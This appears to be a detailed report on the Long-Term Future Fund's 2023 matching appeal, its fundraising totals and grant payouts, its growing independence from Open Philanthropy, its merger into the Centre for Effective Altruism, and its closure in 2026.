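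A commenter with experience in airborne disease made a similar complaint about pandemic work, saying that effective altruists preferred "value-aligned" people to the main experts. When Zhang asked which grants were mistakes, the commenter offered to discuss them privately, so other donors could not judge the examples. There were some checks on favouritism. For example, Zhang expected to withdraw from assessing one group because of a small conflict of interest. But donors could not check everything themselves, since about a tenth of the LTFF's grants in 2022 were anonymous, mostly to protect the recipients' privacy.

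On Manifund, Marcus Abramovitch called the $200,000 for Manifold Markets one of the LTFF's worst grants, arguing that a private company with investors did not need charity. Austin Chen of Manifold replied that when the LTFF made the grant, the team had not yet formed a company and had raised only $22,000, all of it in grants. Because Manifold was Manifund's parent, Zhang asked Manifund not to promote the LTFF's appeal, and asked people who gave out money through the site not to donate to the LTFF if they had received LTFF funding in the past year.

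#### Helping AI companies by accident

Several fund managers replied to sapphire, the LessWrong user who had withheld $300,000 to $400,000 for fear that safety funding speeds up AI. Zhang doubted that any longtermist project could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of being beneficial overall, and acknowledged that some grantees later worked at AI companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind. Zhang thought the LTFF was more careful about the risk of speeding up AI than most large longtermist funders, but that a sensible donor who cared only about that risk could probably do better by choosing projects directly.

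Lawrence Chan argued that a shortage of grants probably led more researchers to join Anthropic, because there were few other safety jobs. Chan knew of people interviewing there for teams that make AI more capable only because they wanted a fairly secure job close to safety. Chan suspected that many of the people the LTFF could not afford to fund would be less likely to join such a company if they had a grant. Chan also believed that most of the safety community's advances in AI had come from people trying to make AI more capable, and that safety research had accidentally contributed much less. Habryka, however, found it plausible that AI companies had captured much of the safety movement for their own ends.

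None of this was likely to persuade sapphire, and the match gave donors like sapphire no extra reason to give. Open Philanthropy also funded AI safety, so its matching money might only have moved from one safety project to another.

#### Problems the fund did not expect to fix

Linch and calebp listed three drawbacks they considered structural. One was that grantees relied on one small grant after another. Another was that the fund had weak control over grantees, which made it harder to stop them from publishing dangerous information or damaging the movement's reputation.

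The third was centralisation. Donors to the LTFF let a few managers choose the grants, and those managers' mistakes would affect everyone's money. Linch and calebp advised people who disliked this, or who knew of better projects, to give directly. The LTFF concentrated decisions more than if many donors had each chosen their own projects, but less than if small projects had been left to Open Philanthropy.

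On Manifund, Zhang also warned that a mediocre but "good enough" LTFF might discourage better competitors. Hepburn later argued that this was already happening. Hepburn would have opposed closing the fund, because it did work that nobody else was trying to do, but believed that nobody designing a fund from scratch would have built it the same way.

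## How much was raised, and what was it spent on?

Donors gave enough to claim the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) full match by 21 December 2023, six weeks before the offer ended. The fund received at least $5.25M from public donations and the match combined, compared with the $6.2M it wanted. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) had claimed less than half of its match by mid-January.

### The record from September to January

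Most of the LTFF's matched donations came early. On 13 September, two weeks after the main appeal, Linch reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1M and the EAIF about $0.5M. These totals included money in the bank and very firm promises, but not potential donations from several large donors, some of them institutions, who were still deciding. The match brought the totals to $3.3M for the LTFF and $1.5M for the EAIF, which Linch thought was enough to end the worst of the shortage.

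According to a December note on the EA Funds announcement, the LTFF's match was full, although the public dashboard still showed $3.34M of the $3.5M. Zhang understood that a few donations not yet on the dashboard would cover the difference, which required only $80,000 from the public. The EAIF's match stood at $1.3M, and Zhang did not expect it to fill in time. On 12 January, Barnes, Linch and calebp (2024) wrote in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* that about $2M of the EAIF's match was left and that donors had until 2 February to use it.

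| | LTFF, public donations | LTFF, match | EAIF, public donations | EAIF, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | $1.1M | $2.2M | $0.5M | $1.0M |
| 21 December 2023 | at least $1.75M | $3.5M (full) | $0.65M | $1.3M |
| 12 January 2024 | at least $1.75M | $3.5M (full) | about $0.75M | about $1.5M |

The public donations in the last two rows are inferred from the match, so the $5.25M total for the LTFF is also an inference. It is a minimum, because any gifts after the match filled would add to it. Open Philanthropy was never going to match the remaining $0.95M of the target. Zhang had told donors in September that raising it would be welcome but was not critical.

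The EAIF's final figure is less certain. According to an automatic summary of Zhang (2024), the EAIF's payout report, the fund received $3.2M in donations and matching money in the roughly nine months to the end of March 2024. It had hoped to raise $5M in six months. If Open Philanthropy had matched every donation, its share of the $3.2M would have been two thirds, or $2.1M. The EAIF's match therefore probably ended between $1.5M and $2.1M, well short of the $3.5M on offer.

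Open Philanthropy's grants roughly agree with these figures. Good Ventures dates the $5.03M grant for EA Funds' operations and regranting to December 2023. The two matches totaled $4.8M as of 21 December, which would leave about $0.2M for operations. The check is loose because Open Philanthropy gave no breakdown and the EAIF's match was still open.

### Did the appeal raise more, or just sooner?

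At the rate EA Funds had forecast, the LTFF would have received about $170,000 from the public between 2 August and 13 September. It had $1.1M in cash and firm promises instead, so the August posts clearly had an effect. But Linch thought some regular donors had probably brought their donations forward because the need was urgent.

The $1.75M that filled the match is less impressive next to the $1.6M to $2.6M that Zhang had expected without the August appeal, since it is near the bottom of that range. But it had arrived by 21 December, with the last days of the giving season and all of January still to come, so the final total may have been much higher.

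The money came sooner, while urgent applications were waiting. It is hard to tell whether donors gave the LTFF more over the whole winter than they would have otherwise.

### Jaan Tallinn's money

One large contribution came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on existential risk. He gives much of his funding for this work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks recommenders to assess applicants. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each organisation. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money according to their estimates, and they discuss the results and revise them. The funders decide how much to rely on each recommender and can change the final amounts.

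The full list of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives $692,000 to the LTFF, from Tallinn, in its round for the second half of 2023. In its announcement of the results, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) breaks down Tallinn's support:

| Source of Tallinn's money | Amount |
|---|---|
| SFF's own process | $564,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants, second instalment | $128,059 |
| Subtotal, the $692,000 on SFF's list | $692,059 |
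| Lightspeed Grants, first instalment | $69,600 |
| Total | $761,659 |

Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme designed to make grant decisions quickly, with Tallinn as its main funder. Lightcone Infrastructure ran it, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. Habryka led Lightcone and was also one of the managers of the LTFF, which the programme supported, although about five evaluators assessed the programme's applications.

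The dates would have allowed Tallinn's money to count towards the match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) gave an application deadline of 27 June and a target of distributing the money by the end of September. The LTFF therefore presumably applied before the public knew about the match, and the money was due while the match was open.

But Tallinn probably gave too much to qualify, because the match excluded donors who seemed to give more than $20M a year to the field. According to a copy of SFF's home page on Longterm Wiki, SFF organised $33M in gifts and grants in 2023. Some of that came from the Future of Life Institute, but the grants SFF lists under Tallinn's name for the first half of the year alone add up to about $20M. A few of these, such as one to a charter cities group, might fall outside the areas Open Philanthropy had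 in mind, but Tallinn would still almost certainly have passed the limit over the full year.

If Open Philanthropy did not match Tallinn's money and all of it arrived during the six months, the LTFF received at least $6.0M, nearly its whole target. If Open Philanthropy did match it, the confirmed total stays at $5.25M, and Tallinn supplied more than 40% of the public donations needed to fill the match. The first possibility seems much more likely.

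### Donations through Manifund

The LTFF also raised money on Manifund, where Zhang had posted an appeal for the same $6.2M. Manifund gave some people, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects of their choice. One of them, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, kept enough of his budget to fund any really good opportunities that came up and committed the rest to the LTFF.

Hubinger had once been a fund manager at the LTFF and disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Hubinger made the gift because the LTFF's grants had been consistently impressive and it seemed to need money more than usual. Hubinger's main reservation was that the gift partly defeated the purpose of regranting, since Manifund had spread its money among individuals so that they could find projects established funders might miss, and Hubinger was giving money to an established funder.

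Other donors on the page gave similar reasons. Callum McDougall said he knew of many great projects applying to the LTFF and called the match an additional reason to give. Adrian Kelly wanted to support the fund because it had backed favourites such as Manifold. Manifund later added $25,437 from Manifold's charity programme for the first half of 2024, too late for most or all of it to be matched. Zhang later reported that the LTFF had passed both the Manifund donations and the matching money on to its grantees.

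### Why did only one fund fill its match?

The two funds had the same matching offer and deadline and made a joint appeal, but the EAIF started with far fewer donations, which explains a large part of the difference. To fill its match in six months, the LTFF needed about 2.4 times the public donations EA Funds had forecast for it, while the EAIF needed about 4.4 times its forecast.

| 2 August to 21 December | LTFF | EAIF |
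|---|---|---|
| Forecast public donations | $0.56M | $0.31M |
| Actual public donations | at least $1.75M | $0.65M |
| Actual as a multiple of forecast | at least 3.1 | 2.1 |

The EAIF also did much better than forecast. If it had done as well as the LTFF relative to its own forecast, it would have raised nearly $1M from the public by 21 December and received $1.95M from the match, still far below the cap. The EAIF also had fewer past donors to ask because it had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

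Explanations for the remaining gap, between 3.1 and 2.1, are mostly conjecture. The most likely explanation is that the EAIF was harder to explain to donors. In the appeal, Linch admitted that the fund needed a more coherent strategy and a clearer case for donors, and said that much of this would depend on a new chair it had not yet found. The LTFF had shown donors in August what an extra dollar might buy, but the EAIF did not do so until October, after the most urgent part of the campaign.

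The campaign also gave the LTFF more attention. Habryka and Chan, the two fund managers Linch Zhang quoted at the top of the appeal, were both talking about the LTFF. Zhang, who did most of the public fundraising, was an LTFF manager, and the Manifund appeal was for that fund alone.

Donors may have preferred AI safety to building the effective altruism community. Linch recommended the EAIF to people who believed that effective altruism had been very good for the world. That was probably harder to argue less than a year after FTX collapsed. Public concern about AI was also rising. It is not possible to separate this explanation from the others using the published figures, because EA Funds did not survey the people who chose one fund over the other.

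Linch also suggested the EAIF to donors who thought extra money would be about equally useful at either fund, because the EAIF had less money. Zhang made a similar suggestion in December, when only the EAIF had matching money left. Few people seem to have followed it. Between 21 December and 12 January, which includes the end of the US tax year, the EAIF's match rose by only about $200,000, which implies around $100,000 in public donations.

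### What the funds paid out

The LTFF's two payout reports, by Bergal and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, show that the fund became much more selective. The monthly figures and average grants are calculated from the reports' totals.

| LTFF | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Grants recommended | $13.0M | $6.29M |
| Grants paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
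| Number of grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Recommended per month | $810,000 | $570,000 |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $490,000 |
| Average grant paid | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share accepted, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The fund saved money by making fewer grants, while their average size hardly changed. In the second period, it recommended grants worth 57% of the $1M monthly target it had stated in August 2023.

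Desk rejections, which are quick refusals without a full assessment, fell from about 25% of applications in the first period to about 19% in the second. The fall in the acceptance rate therefore came from applications that managers had fully assessed. The higher funding bar explains that fall better than an influx of poor applications, which would probably have made desk rejections more common.

The second period began three months before the match, so its figures don't isolate the appeal's effect. The LTFF spent an average of about $1M a month from March to May 2023, before it put many grants on hold. If May was typical of those months, the fund paid out about $440,000 a month from June to the following March. That is less than the $550,000 a month that Linch had expected in September that the fund could afford, even though it received a lot more money after that.

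The fund had probably not spent all of the new money by the end of March. It had about $1M in early July and took in at least $5.25M after that. On the same assumption about May, it paid out at most $4.4M between July and March, leaving at least $1.9M. Up to $0.9M of this would have been for grants approved but not yet paid. The rest was close to its reserve the previous July.

The timing of Open Philanthropy's payments may have caused part of the delay. If the December grant was the matching money, the LTFF had to rely on public donations and its reserve through the autumn, though it could make some commitments in advance. Lowering the funding bar again after the money arrived also took time, and the part-time managers still had to assess each application.

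The EAIF's spending seems to have slowed even more. The fund received $3.2M in the nine months to the end of March 2024 and had $2.3M in reserve at the end, so it had spent about $0.9M plus whatever it held at the start. In 2022 it had paid out $13M. The reserve is surprising because Barnes and colleagues had told donors in January that many great projects were getting too little funding or none because money was short. Late matching money could explain part of the reserve. The fund was also shifting towards research on which causes matter most and community building that did not favour any one cause, so it may have held back some money until its plans were clearer.

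### Three of the LTFF's grants

Donors cannot trace their gifts to particular grants because the fund pooled its money, and it may have approved some of this period's grants before the appeal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the highlights they chose look better than the average grant, but these highlights do show the sort of work the fund was sustaining.

The smallest grant was $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent computing power. Clymer wanted to know whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks will also follow them on hard ones, where the people training it cannot check its answers. He trained models on feedback from non-experts and had experts judge the results. The models often failed to follow instructions on the hard tasks, even when they could very probably have given the right answer. Instead they favoured responses that resembled ordinary text from the internet.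 This was Clymer's first technical project in AI safety, and it produced a published paper and a benchmark.

Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months, as part of two years of support at that rate. The grant was for tools to help alignment researchers, but Smith and colleagues became known for their work with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, which makes it easier to work out what each one represents. The fund had also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper.

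Zhang thought the work on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, was some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field strongly disagreed about the independent researchers' work, and thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because only its evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but lacked the technical knowledge to settle it. Zhang also believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had funded. That could be a success for the grants, or an example of what sapphire was worried about.

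The third grant, $121,575, went to Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. It covered a one-year stipend of $71,000, far less than Miles could have earned elsewhere, and about $50,000 for contractors and other costs. The LTFF had been Miles's first significant funder. Miles's videos typically had between 100,000 and 200,000 views, more than almost any other technical material on the subject.

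The case against the grant was that Miles had released no videos for about a year, until a long one shortly before the payout report. The grant also covered an online guide to AI safety and advice to researchers. Zhang thought these were less valuable than the videos, but the manager who assessed the application still considered them significantly better than the fund's marginal grants. Lightspeed Grants also recommended $97,000 for a project listed as "Miles AI Safety Info", presumably the same guide, so at least part of the work might have gone ahead without the LTFF.

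Donors could not see all the grants in this much detail. Twenty-five grantees, who received $790,251, asked the fund to leave their names out of its public reports, and another 13, who received $529,819, asked for no public report at all. If the two groups did not overlap, about a quarter of the money went to people donors could not identify. Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of such grants. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because it can be a nuisance to have their funding made public, though at least one other manager disagreed.

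## Did the fund become less dependent on Open Philanthropy?

Yes, in that by 2025 Open Philanthropy paid for none of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) grants, though it still paid much of the cost of processing them. The fund also no longer had a chair who worked at Open Philanthropy. But the LTFF never found the full-time chair it had advertised for, and in August 2026 its managers stepped back and closed it.

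### Money for grants

The match at first made the fund more dependent on Open Philanthropy, raising Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's income from about 40% to 67%. If Jaan Tallinn's $0.76M was additional to the other income, as seems likely, the share rose to 58% instead.

There is no sign that Open Philanthropy continued matching after January 2024. In their April 2024 payout report, Zhang and colleagues mention only the completed match and say that the fund had distanced itself from Open Philanthropy. A year later, Caleb and colleagues said that Open Philanthropy did not fund EA Funds' grantmaking and they did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. This doesn't rule out a small payment during 2024, but nobody reported one.

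| | Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's grant money | Who paid for operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 40% | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 to January 2024 | 58% to 67% | Mostly Open Philanthropy, probably |
| Early 2025 | None | Open Philanthropy, at least in large part |
| After the merger of July 2025 | None expected | The Centre for Effective Altruism, with Open Philanthropy's support |

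This independence made the fund's income less predictable. Zhang expected its funding bar to vary more than in 2022 and earlier, because it now depended more on individual donations. He hoped to find institutions and larger individual donors who could stabilize the fund and give it a longer runway.

The LTFF also spent well under the $1M a month it had aimed for in 2023. When it closed, EA Funds put its lifetime total at just under $35M, in more than 820 grants. The two payout reports for January 2022 to March 2024 account for $17.5M of that, and 2020 for another $1.3M. Even if the fund had made all its other grants in the 28 months before it closed, it would have spent less than $600,000 a month. The real figure was probably a good deal lower, since the fund also made grants in 2021 and before 2020. This doesn't prove that money was short, because a fund with few staff can also fail to spend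 what it has.

### The cost of running it

In August 2023 Parikh did not know who would pay for EA Funds' operations once the old arrangement ended. Open Philanthropy again paid most of the cost. In January 2025 it recommended two grants totaling $602,000 for operating expenses, mainly the salaries of staff who handled operations and grant logistics. Linch had estimated in 2023 that operations for all four EA Funds would cost about $800,000 a year, so the grants would have covered about nine months at that rate.

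EA Funds wanted other donors to take over more of these costs. Caleb and colleagues reported some success by 2025, "most notably with the Animal Welfare Fund", which suggests the LTFF had made less progress.

This money may have given Open Philanthropy little influence over the fund. If half of the $602,000 was for the LTFF and had to last a year, the fund had about $300,000 for operations. That is around 5% of the roughly $5.9M it paid out in grants in the year to March 2024. Donors could have replaced that sum without much difficulty if they had been willing to pay for salaries and legal work. Caleb and colleagues also expected Open Philanthropy not to restrict grantmaking as a condition of its support.

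The fund still could not pay its grantees without staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy covered. The 2023 concern that small projects would hesitate to criticise their only realistic funder also applied, to a lesser degree, to EA Funds itself.

### Who led the fund

Bergal's departure as chair ended the LTFF's closest personal tie to Open Philanthropy, but she was hard to replace. In the September 2023 question session, Linch said the ideal successor would have a deep technical background, especially in AI alignment, and be reliable, with good general judgement. He thought that new scientific fields usually did well when the people directing the money were good at the science but not the very best, and that a funder led by people who couldn't follow the work would end up letting mediocre researchers set its agenda.

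Reliability mattered because nothing could go ahead until the chair acted. Zhang ruled himself out partly over reliability and partly because he thought his technical knowledge was not deep enough. He also wanted a chair honest enough to tell donors about the fund's mistakes even when that would cost it money.

Nobody from outside took the job of chair. Parikh became interim chair while running EA Funds, and by April 2024 the fund had stopped considering new candidates. Zhang and colleagues called the job advertisement "mostly a historical curiosity" by then and did not explain why the search had ended. Parikh continued to lead the fund until it closed.

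One clear improvement was that Zhang joined EA Funds full-time, with a focus on the LTFF, which had previously relied on people who gave it a few hours a week. But a year later EA Funds, which handled more than $10M a year and made grants in several countries, had only two full-time employees. Most of its grantmakers were still part-time contractors.

The separation therefore addressed the conflicting roles, as intended, but did much less about how much attention the fund got from its leaders. Zhang was puzzled by Bergal's doubts about whether the LTFF deserved her time, since naively her fifth hour of the week at the fund should have been worth more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy, given how much bigger Open Philanthropy was. Her successors didn't work at Open Philanthropy, but they had other jobs, and the same question about time arose again in 2026.

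### Whose judgement?

Before the separation, the LTFF had apparently tried to keep its funding bar close to Open Philanthropy's, and some of its managers were inclined to defer to Open Philanthropy. Afterwards, the bar depended mostly on how much money the fund had.

There is also some evidence that the LTFF's managers thought independently about what to fund. The fund announced that it would be somewhat stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behaviour. Its managers still liked the field, but other funders and employers had become interested in it, partly because of LTFF grantees' work. In December 2024 Zhang wrote that a well-funded LTFF could fund areas that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had recently decided to leave for reasons other than expected impact. He also thought the fund could tolerate more public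 controversy than most.

Habryka, one of the fund's managers, told donors in September 2023 that he had many disagreements with Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. He had been on the fund throughout the period when it was supposedly too close to Open Philanthropy, so the managers can't all have deferred to Open Philanthropy then.

None of this shows how far the two funders' decisions diverged. Neither published a comparison, such as a count of the LTFF grants that Open Philanthropy would have refused. A fund that looks for gaps left by a larger funder still bases its programme partly on that funder's choices. One reader of Zhang's December 2024 post took this further and suggested that the LTFF leave most early-career grants to Open Philanthropy, so that it could concentrate on work Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund or on the LTFF's own advantages, such as speed.

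By 2026 the most specific complaint about outside influence concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) rather than Open Philanthropy. CEA bore the legal and reputational risk of the LTFF's grants after EA Funds merged into it. Parikh wrote that over time he had found himself shaping what he was willing to consider around CEA's "operational realities".

### Why Zhang warned that the fund might close

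Zhang had warned in September 2023 that the LTFF might have to shrink or close if its income stayed at about $100,000 a month. At the average grant size of $38,000, that income would have paid for two or three grants a month once the match ended. The fund made about 13 a month in the year to March 2024. Most of its managers had other valuable work to do, and Zhang thought keeping them at a fund that was doing little would take valuable time away from that work.

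He described the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. The fund needed money, good staff and good applications to do well, and it was hard to get any of them without the others. A strong candidate for chair would want to be fairly confident that the fund would distribute enough money to be worth their time, and many would also want a guaranteed salary. Applicants would eventually stop applying if they could not tell whether the fund would be able to pay them. Zhang expected that to take many months because the fund still had "some goodwill" left.

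Zhang did not think this outcome very likely. He also said the main exception to his worry was that closing the fund would do much less harm if a great new grantmaker appeared or an existing one expanded into the LTFF's area.

The fund's finances recovered, and applications apparently did too. In late 2024 Zhang reported that more than two thirds of the participants in each round of MATS (the research programme formerly called SERI MATS) usually applied to the LTFF, many or most of them competitively. But the fund never found the chair it was looking for. The shortage of money may have contributed, since anyone considering the job in the autumn of 2023 had to do so before the match was filled. However, the fund had its money by the time it stopped looking, so the shortage is at best a partial explanation.

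### Looking for other donors

In December 2023, the month the match filled, the LTFF's grantmaking team launched a second fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). The AI safety grants listed on an early version of its *Grants* page were all grants the same people had recommended at the LTFF, including $200,000 for computing equipment for a research group at the University of Cambridge. According to the page, ARM Fund would take a similar approach but address only catastrophic risks from AI.

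The ARM Fund presumably appealed to donors because they could support this team's work on AI without endorsing longtermism or funding the occasional grant for something else. Most of the LTFF's money already went to AI, so some of the ARM Fund's donors might otherwise have given to the LTFF. The ARM Fund eventually attracted substantial sums, and in the summer of 2026 Habryka expected it to put about $2M into a single funding round.

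Zhang's December 2024 appeal was the LTFF's fullest case for itself since the match. He argued that something like the fund should exist at a reasonable scale, which would take well over $1M a year. A million dollars buys about ten person-years at $100,000 each. Split between training and research, it might support five to ten people moving into the field and two to five full-time independent researchers. Zhang called this a minimum and said it was arguably too small.

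The 2023 appeal's request for $1M a month differs greatly in scale from Zhang's 2024 figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the managers had estimated how much they could spend on grants above a chosen bar, while Zhang estimated the least a fund could spend and still do its job. Even donors who fully accepted his argument would not have known whether the LTFF should get $2M or $10M. He acknowledged that a full case would need to cover the fund's marginal grants, estimates of cost-effectiveness and comparisons with other places to give.

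Zhang also used independence in a new sense, to mean independence from AI companies. These companies employed a large share of the people doing technical safety research, and researchers who hoped to work at one might be reluctant to criticise it. Most of the other big funders had real or perceived conflicts of interest because, for example, their donors had large investments in AI companies or their leaders had friends running them. Zhang did not think the LTFF came anywhere near balancing this influence, but he thought having one funder try was much better than having none.

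Zhang doubted that anyone else would have done the LTFF's work if it had closed. Nearly three years after talk of closing the fund in early 2022, many of the proposed replacements had not appeared, and others had closed soon after starting or settled on a narrower scope. He was pleased that new training programmes were relieving the fund of some career grants, but sceptical that comprehensive replacements would arrive soon.

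No public breakdown shows how broad the LTFF's support became after the match. Support from hundreds of steady donors would have made the fund independent in a very different way than support from a few rich ones.

### The merger into the Centre for Effective Altruism

Effective Ventures, the legal home of EA Funds, was winding down, so EA Funds had to move. It rejoined CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025, instead of becoming an independent organisation.

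Caleb and colleagues thought EA Funds was most likely to survive inside CEA. EA Funds had depended on Effective Ventures more heavily than its sister projects did, because its grants were complicated to administer and few of its staff knew how to do it. CEA was already building an operations team, led by a former director of internal operations at Open Philanthropy. The two organisations also hoped that fundraising together would bring new donors into effective altruism. Because of the move, EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations for two months, so applicants who succeeded in that period could not be paid before August.

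The merger post acknowledges "some tension" between diversifying the movement's funding and a merger that might make it harder for projects competing with CEA to get money. The grantmakers might also favour CEA's interests in ways that nobody could fully correct. Caleb and colleagues decided that the gain in stability outweighed these drawbacks, and said they would welcome other well-run funders.

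Some rules limited how CEA, the host organisation, could use the money. Donations to each fund could still be used only for that fund's grants, CEA could not move earlier donations to its own projects, and EA Funds would not make grants to cover CEA's operating costs. Fund managers would keep recommending grants, and CEA would review them for legal and other problems.

This moved the fund neither towards nor away from the independence it had planned in 2023. Open Philanthropy got no say over individual grants, but its money now supported the LTFF's operations through CEA, a larger organisation with its own priorities, and the LTFF's managers had to work within CEA's tolerance for risk.

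In a footnote that now looks prescient, the merger post said EA Funds would consider renaming a fund if its staff or methods changed abruptly, so that donors could see the change. The footnote named the LTFF as the fund most likely to be affected.

### Why the managers closed it

Parikh announced the closure in August 2026, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The fund had about $3.7M left, enough for more than seven months of grants at the rate it made them in the year to March 2024. He was speaking only for himself and warned that other managers might disagree with parts of his account.

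One reason was that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors choose and pay for projects together. Parikh thought some of the managers' other projects complemented the LTFF's work and would do more good than assessing grants directly.

Parikh also doubted that the field's greatest need was more hours of assessment. He thought the harder part of spending billions of dollars well was noticing important ideas that others had overlooked and acting on them quickly. He expected full-time grantmakers to struggle to develop the conviction to back an unfashionable idea, which strengthened the fund's old argument for part-time managers. But small grants take a lot of routine work, and Parikh accepted that CEA benefited from having dedicated people to do it.

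There was also friction with CEA. Most LTFF grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but many of the ones that most excited Parikh did not, because they went to individuals or companies, came close to political advocacy, or might embarrass CEA or effective altruism. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh considered CEA's caution reasonable but said he preferred not to work under it. EA Funds has kept such grants within the successor fund's scope and is trying to make them easier to process.

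The last reason was the growth of other funding in the field. When the LTFF opened in 2017, it had few rivals in AI safety. By 2026 other funders had programmes making many grants for technical research, policy work and career changes, and donors were asking how to spend billions of dollars that AI company employees might give away. This closely matched the exception Zhang had made in 2023, and it came less than two years after he had doubted that comprehensive replacements would appear soon.

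A little caution is fair here because people who close a fund have a reason to emphasise that others can take over. The fund's bank balance supports Parikh's claim that he was not forced to close, but we can't tell from it whether income had been falling, or whether a richer fund could have hired a chair who wanted to stay.

EA Funds could have kept the LTFF's name and appointed new managers. Parikh argued that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular managers, and that donors had trusted those managers. A new team under the old name would have inherited a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned.

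### Where the remaining money went

The managers planned to give about $0.9M, a quarter of the balance, to the successor fund. The remaining $2.8M or so would go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Habryka provisionally put the LTFF's contribution to the first round at around $2M, which would have left roughly $0.8M for the fund to pay out in its usual way.

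Lightcone Commons uses a version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process for combining evaluators' estimates, and funders may also rank projects themselves. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the amounts they are giving away in the round. If a fund with $2M and a donor with $8M both want a project to receive $100,000, the fund pays $20,000 and the donor $80,000. If the donor wants the project to receive $150,000, the donor pays the last $50,000 alone.

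The 2023 match was a cruder way of coordinating funders than Lightcone Commons. Open Philanthropy had committed its money before the LTFF chose its grants, whereas each funder on Lightcone Commons sees the applications and the likely division of costs before promising anything, and can leave. The LTFF's money could still attract money from other funders, but only for projects they also wanted to support.

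The first round's expected funders included Tallinn, the ARM Fund, some anonymous donors and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Habryka expected them to give $15M to $25M in total, so the LTFF's share would have been about a tenth. A person who applied to the LTFF in 2026 could therefore have received a grant paid partly by Moskovitz. This connection is looser than the old one, because several donors and competing evaluators took part, and the LTFF's managers kept the final decision over the fund's own money.

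Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, waived its usual 5% fee on the LTFF's contribution so that it would not appear to be profiting from his fund. A reader welcomed this but said the larger conflict of interest was in who got the grants, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. The reader thought this was unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the grants for its first round.

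According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the LTFF no longer takes applications or donations. Its successor is the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, with Parikh as an adviser. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, the new fund has a full-time team, accepts applications at any time, and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for new projects. Work on biological or nuclear risks qualifies only where it overlaps with AI.

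The new fund's organisers rejected much of Parikh's case against full-time grantmaking. They had seen the Animal Welfare Fund grow after its chair went full-time and hired a team, and believed these changes were the main reason for its success. They also declined to promise response times until they could meet them, which may be the clearest lesson they took from the LTFF. The new fund's first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026.

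### Does the closure count against the 2023 plan?

Financially, the LTFF apparently did become less dependent on Open Philanthropy. EA Funds wanted it to survive without Open Philanthropy's grants, and it apparently did so for about two and a half years after the match ended. Its closure was not caused by Open Philanthropy withdrawing support, and the managers had enough money to wind it down slowly.

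The plan did worse at building an institution. Linch and calebp had hoped in 2023 for a strong independent fund, but a fund is not very strong if it has to close when a handful of busy people move on. The separation may have added to this weakness by ruling out Open Philanthropy's staff as chairs, which shrank an already small pool of candidates. The old arrangement probably would not have lasted either. Bergal had struggled to divide her time, and other work would still have drawn people away and CEA would still have had legal worries, whoever paid for the grants.

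Open Philanthropy could instead have given the LTFF a fixed grant of $1.5M every six months, its 2022 rate, on condition that the fund hire a full-time chair. That might have made the fund more durable while leaving it more dependent. Nobody knows whether a good candidate would have taken the job. But critics of the plan should probably compare it with this alternative, because most of the fund's later troubles involved staffing.

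The small projects that the plan was supposed to protect had more places to apply in 2026 than in 2023, which matters more to them than whether the LTFF was one of those places. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, is still much larger than most of the alternatives. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety organisation Redwood Research runs on a $36M grant from Coefficient Giving. That is slightly more than the LTFF gave away in its entire existence.

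The newer money may also be less varied than the list of donors suggests. Stan writes that a further $40bn a year depends on the stock market listings of two companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, published on 26 November 2026 after Anthropic had gone public, Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the employees of AI companies, are heavily exposed to AI. If so, one crash could hit most of the field's donors at once, as the failure of FTX did on a smaller scale in 2022. One of the people Chen consulted wondered whether this would matter much, since money for AI safety might be worth far less if AI had stalled.
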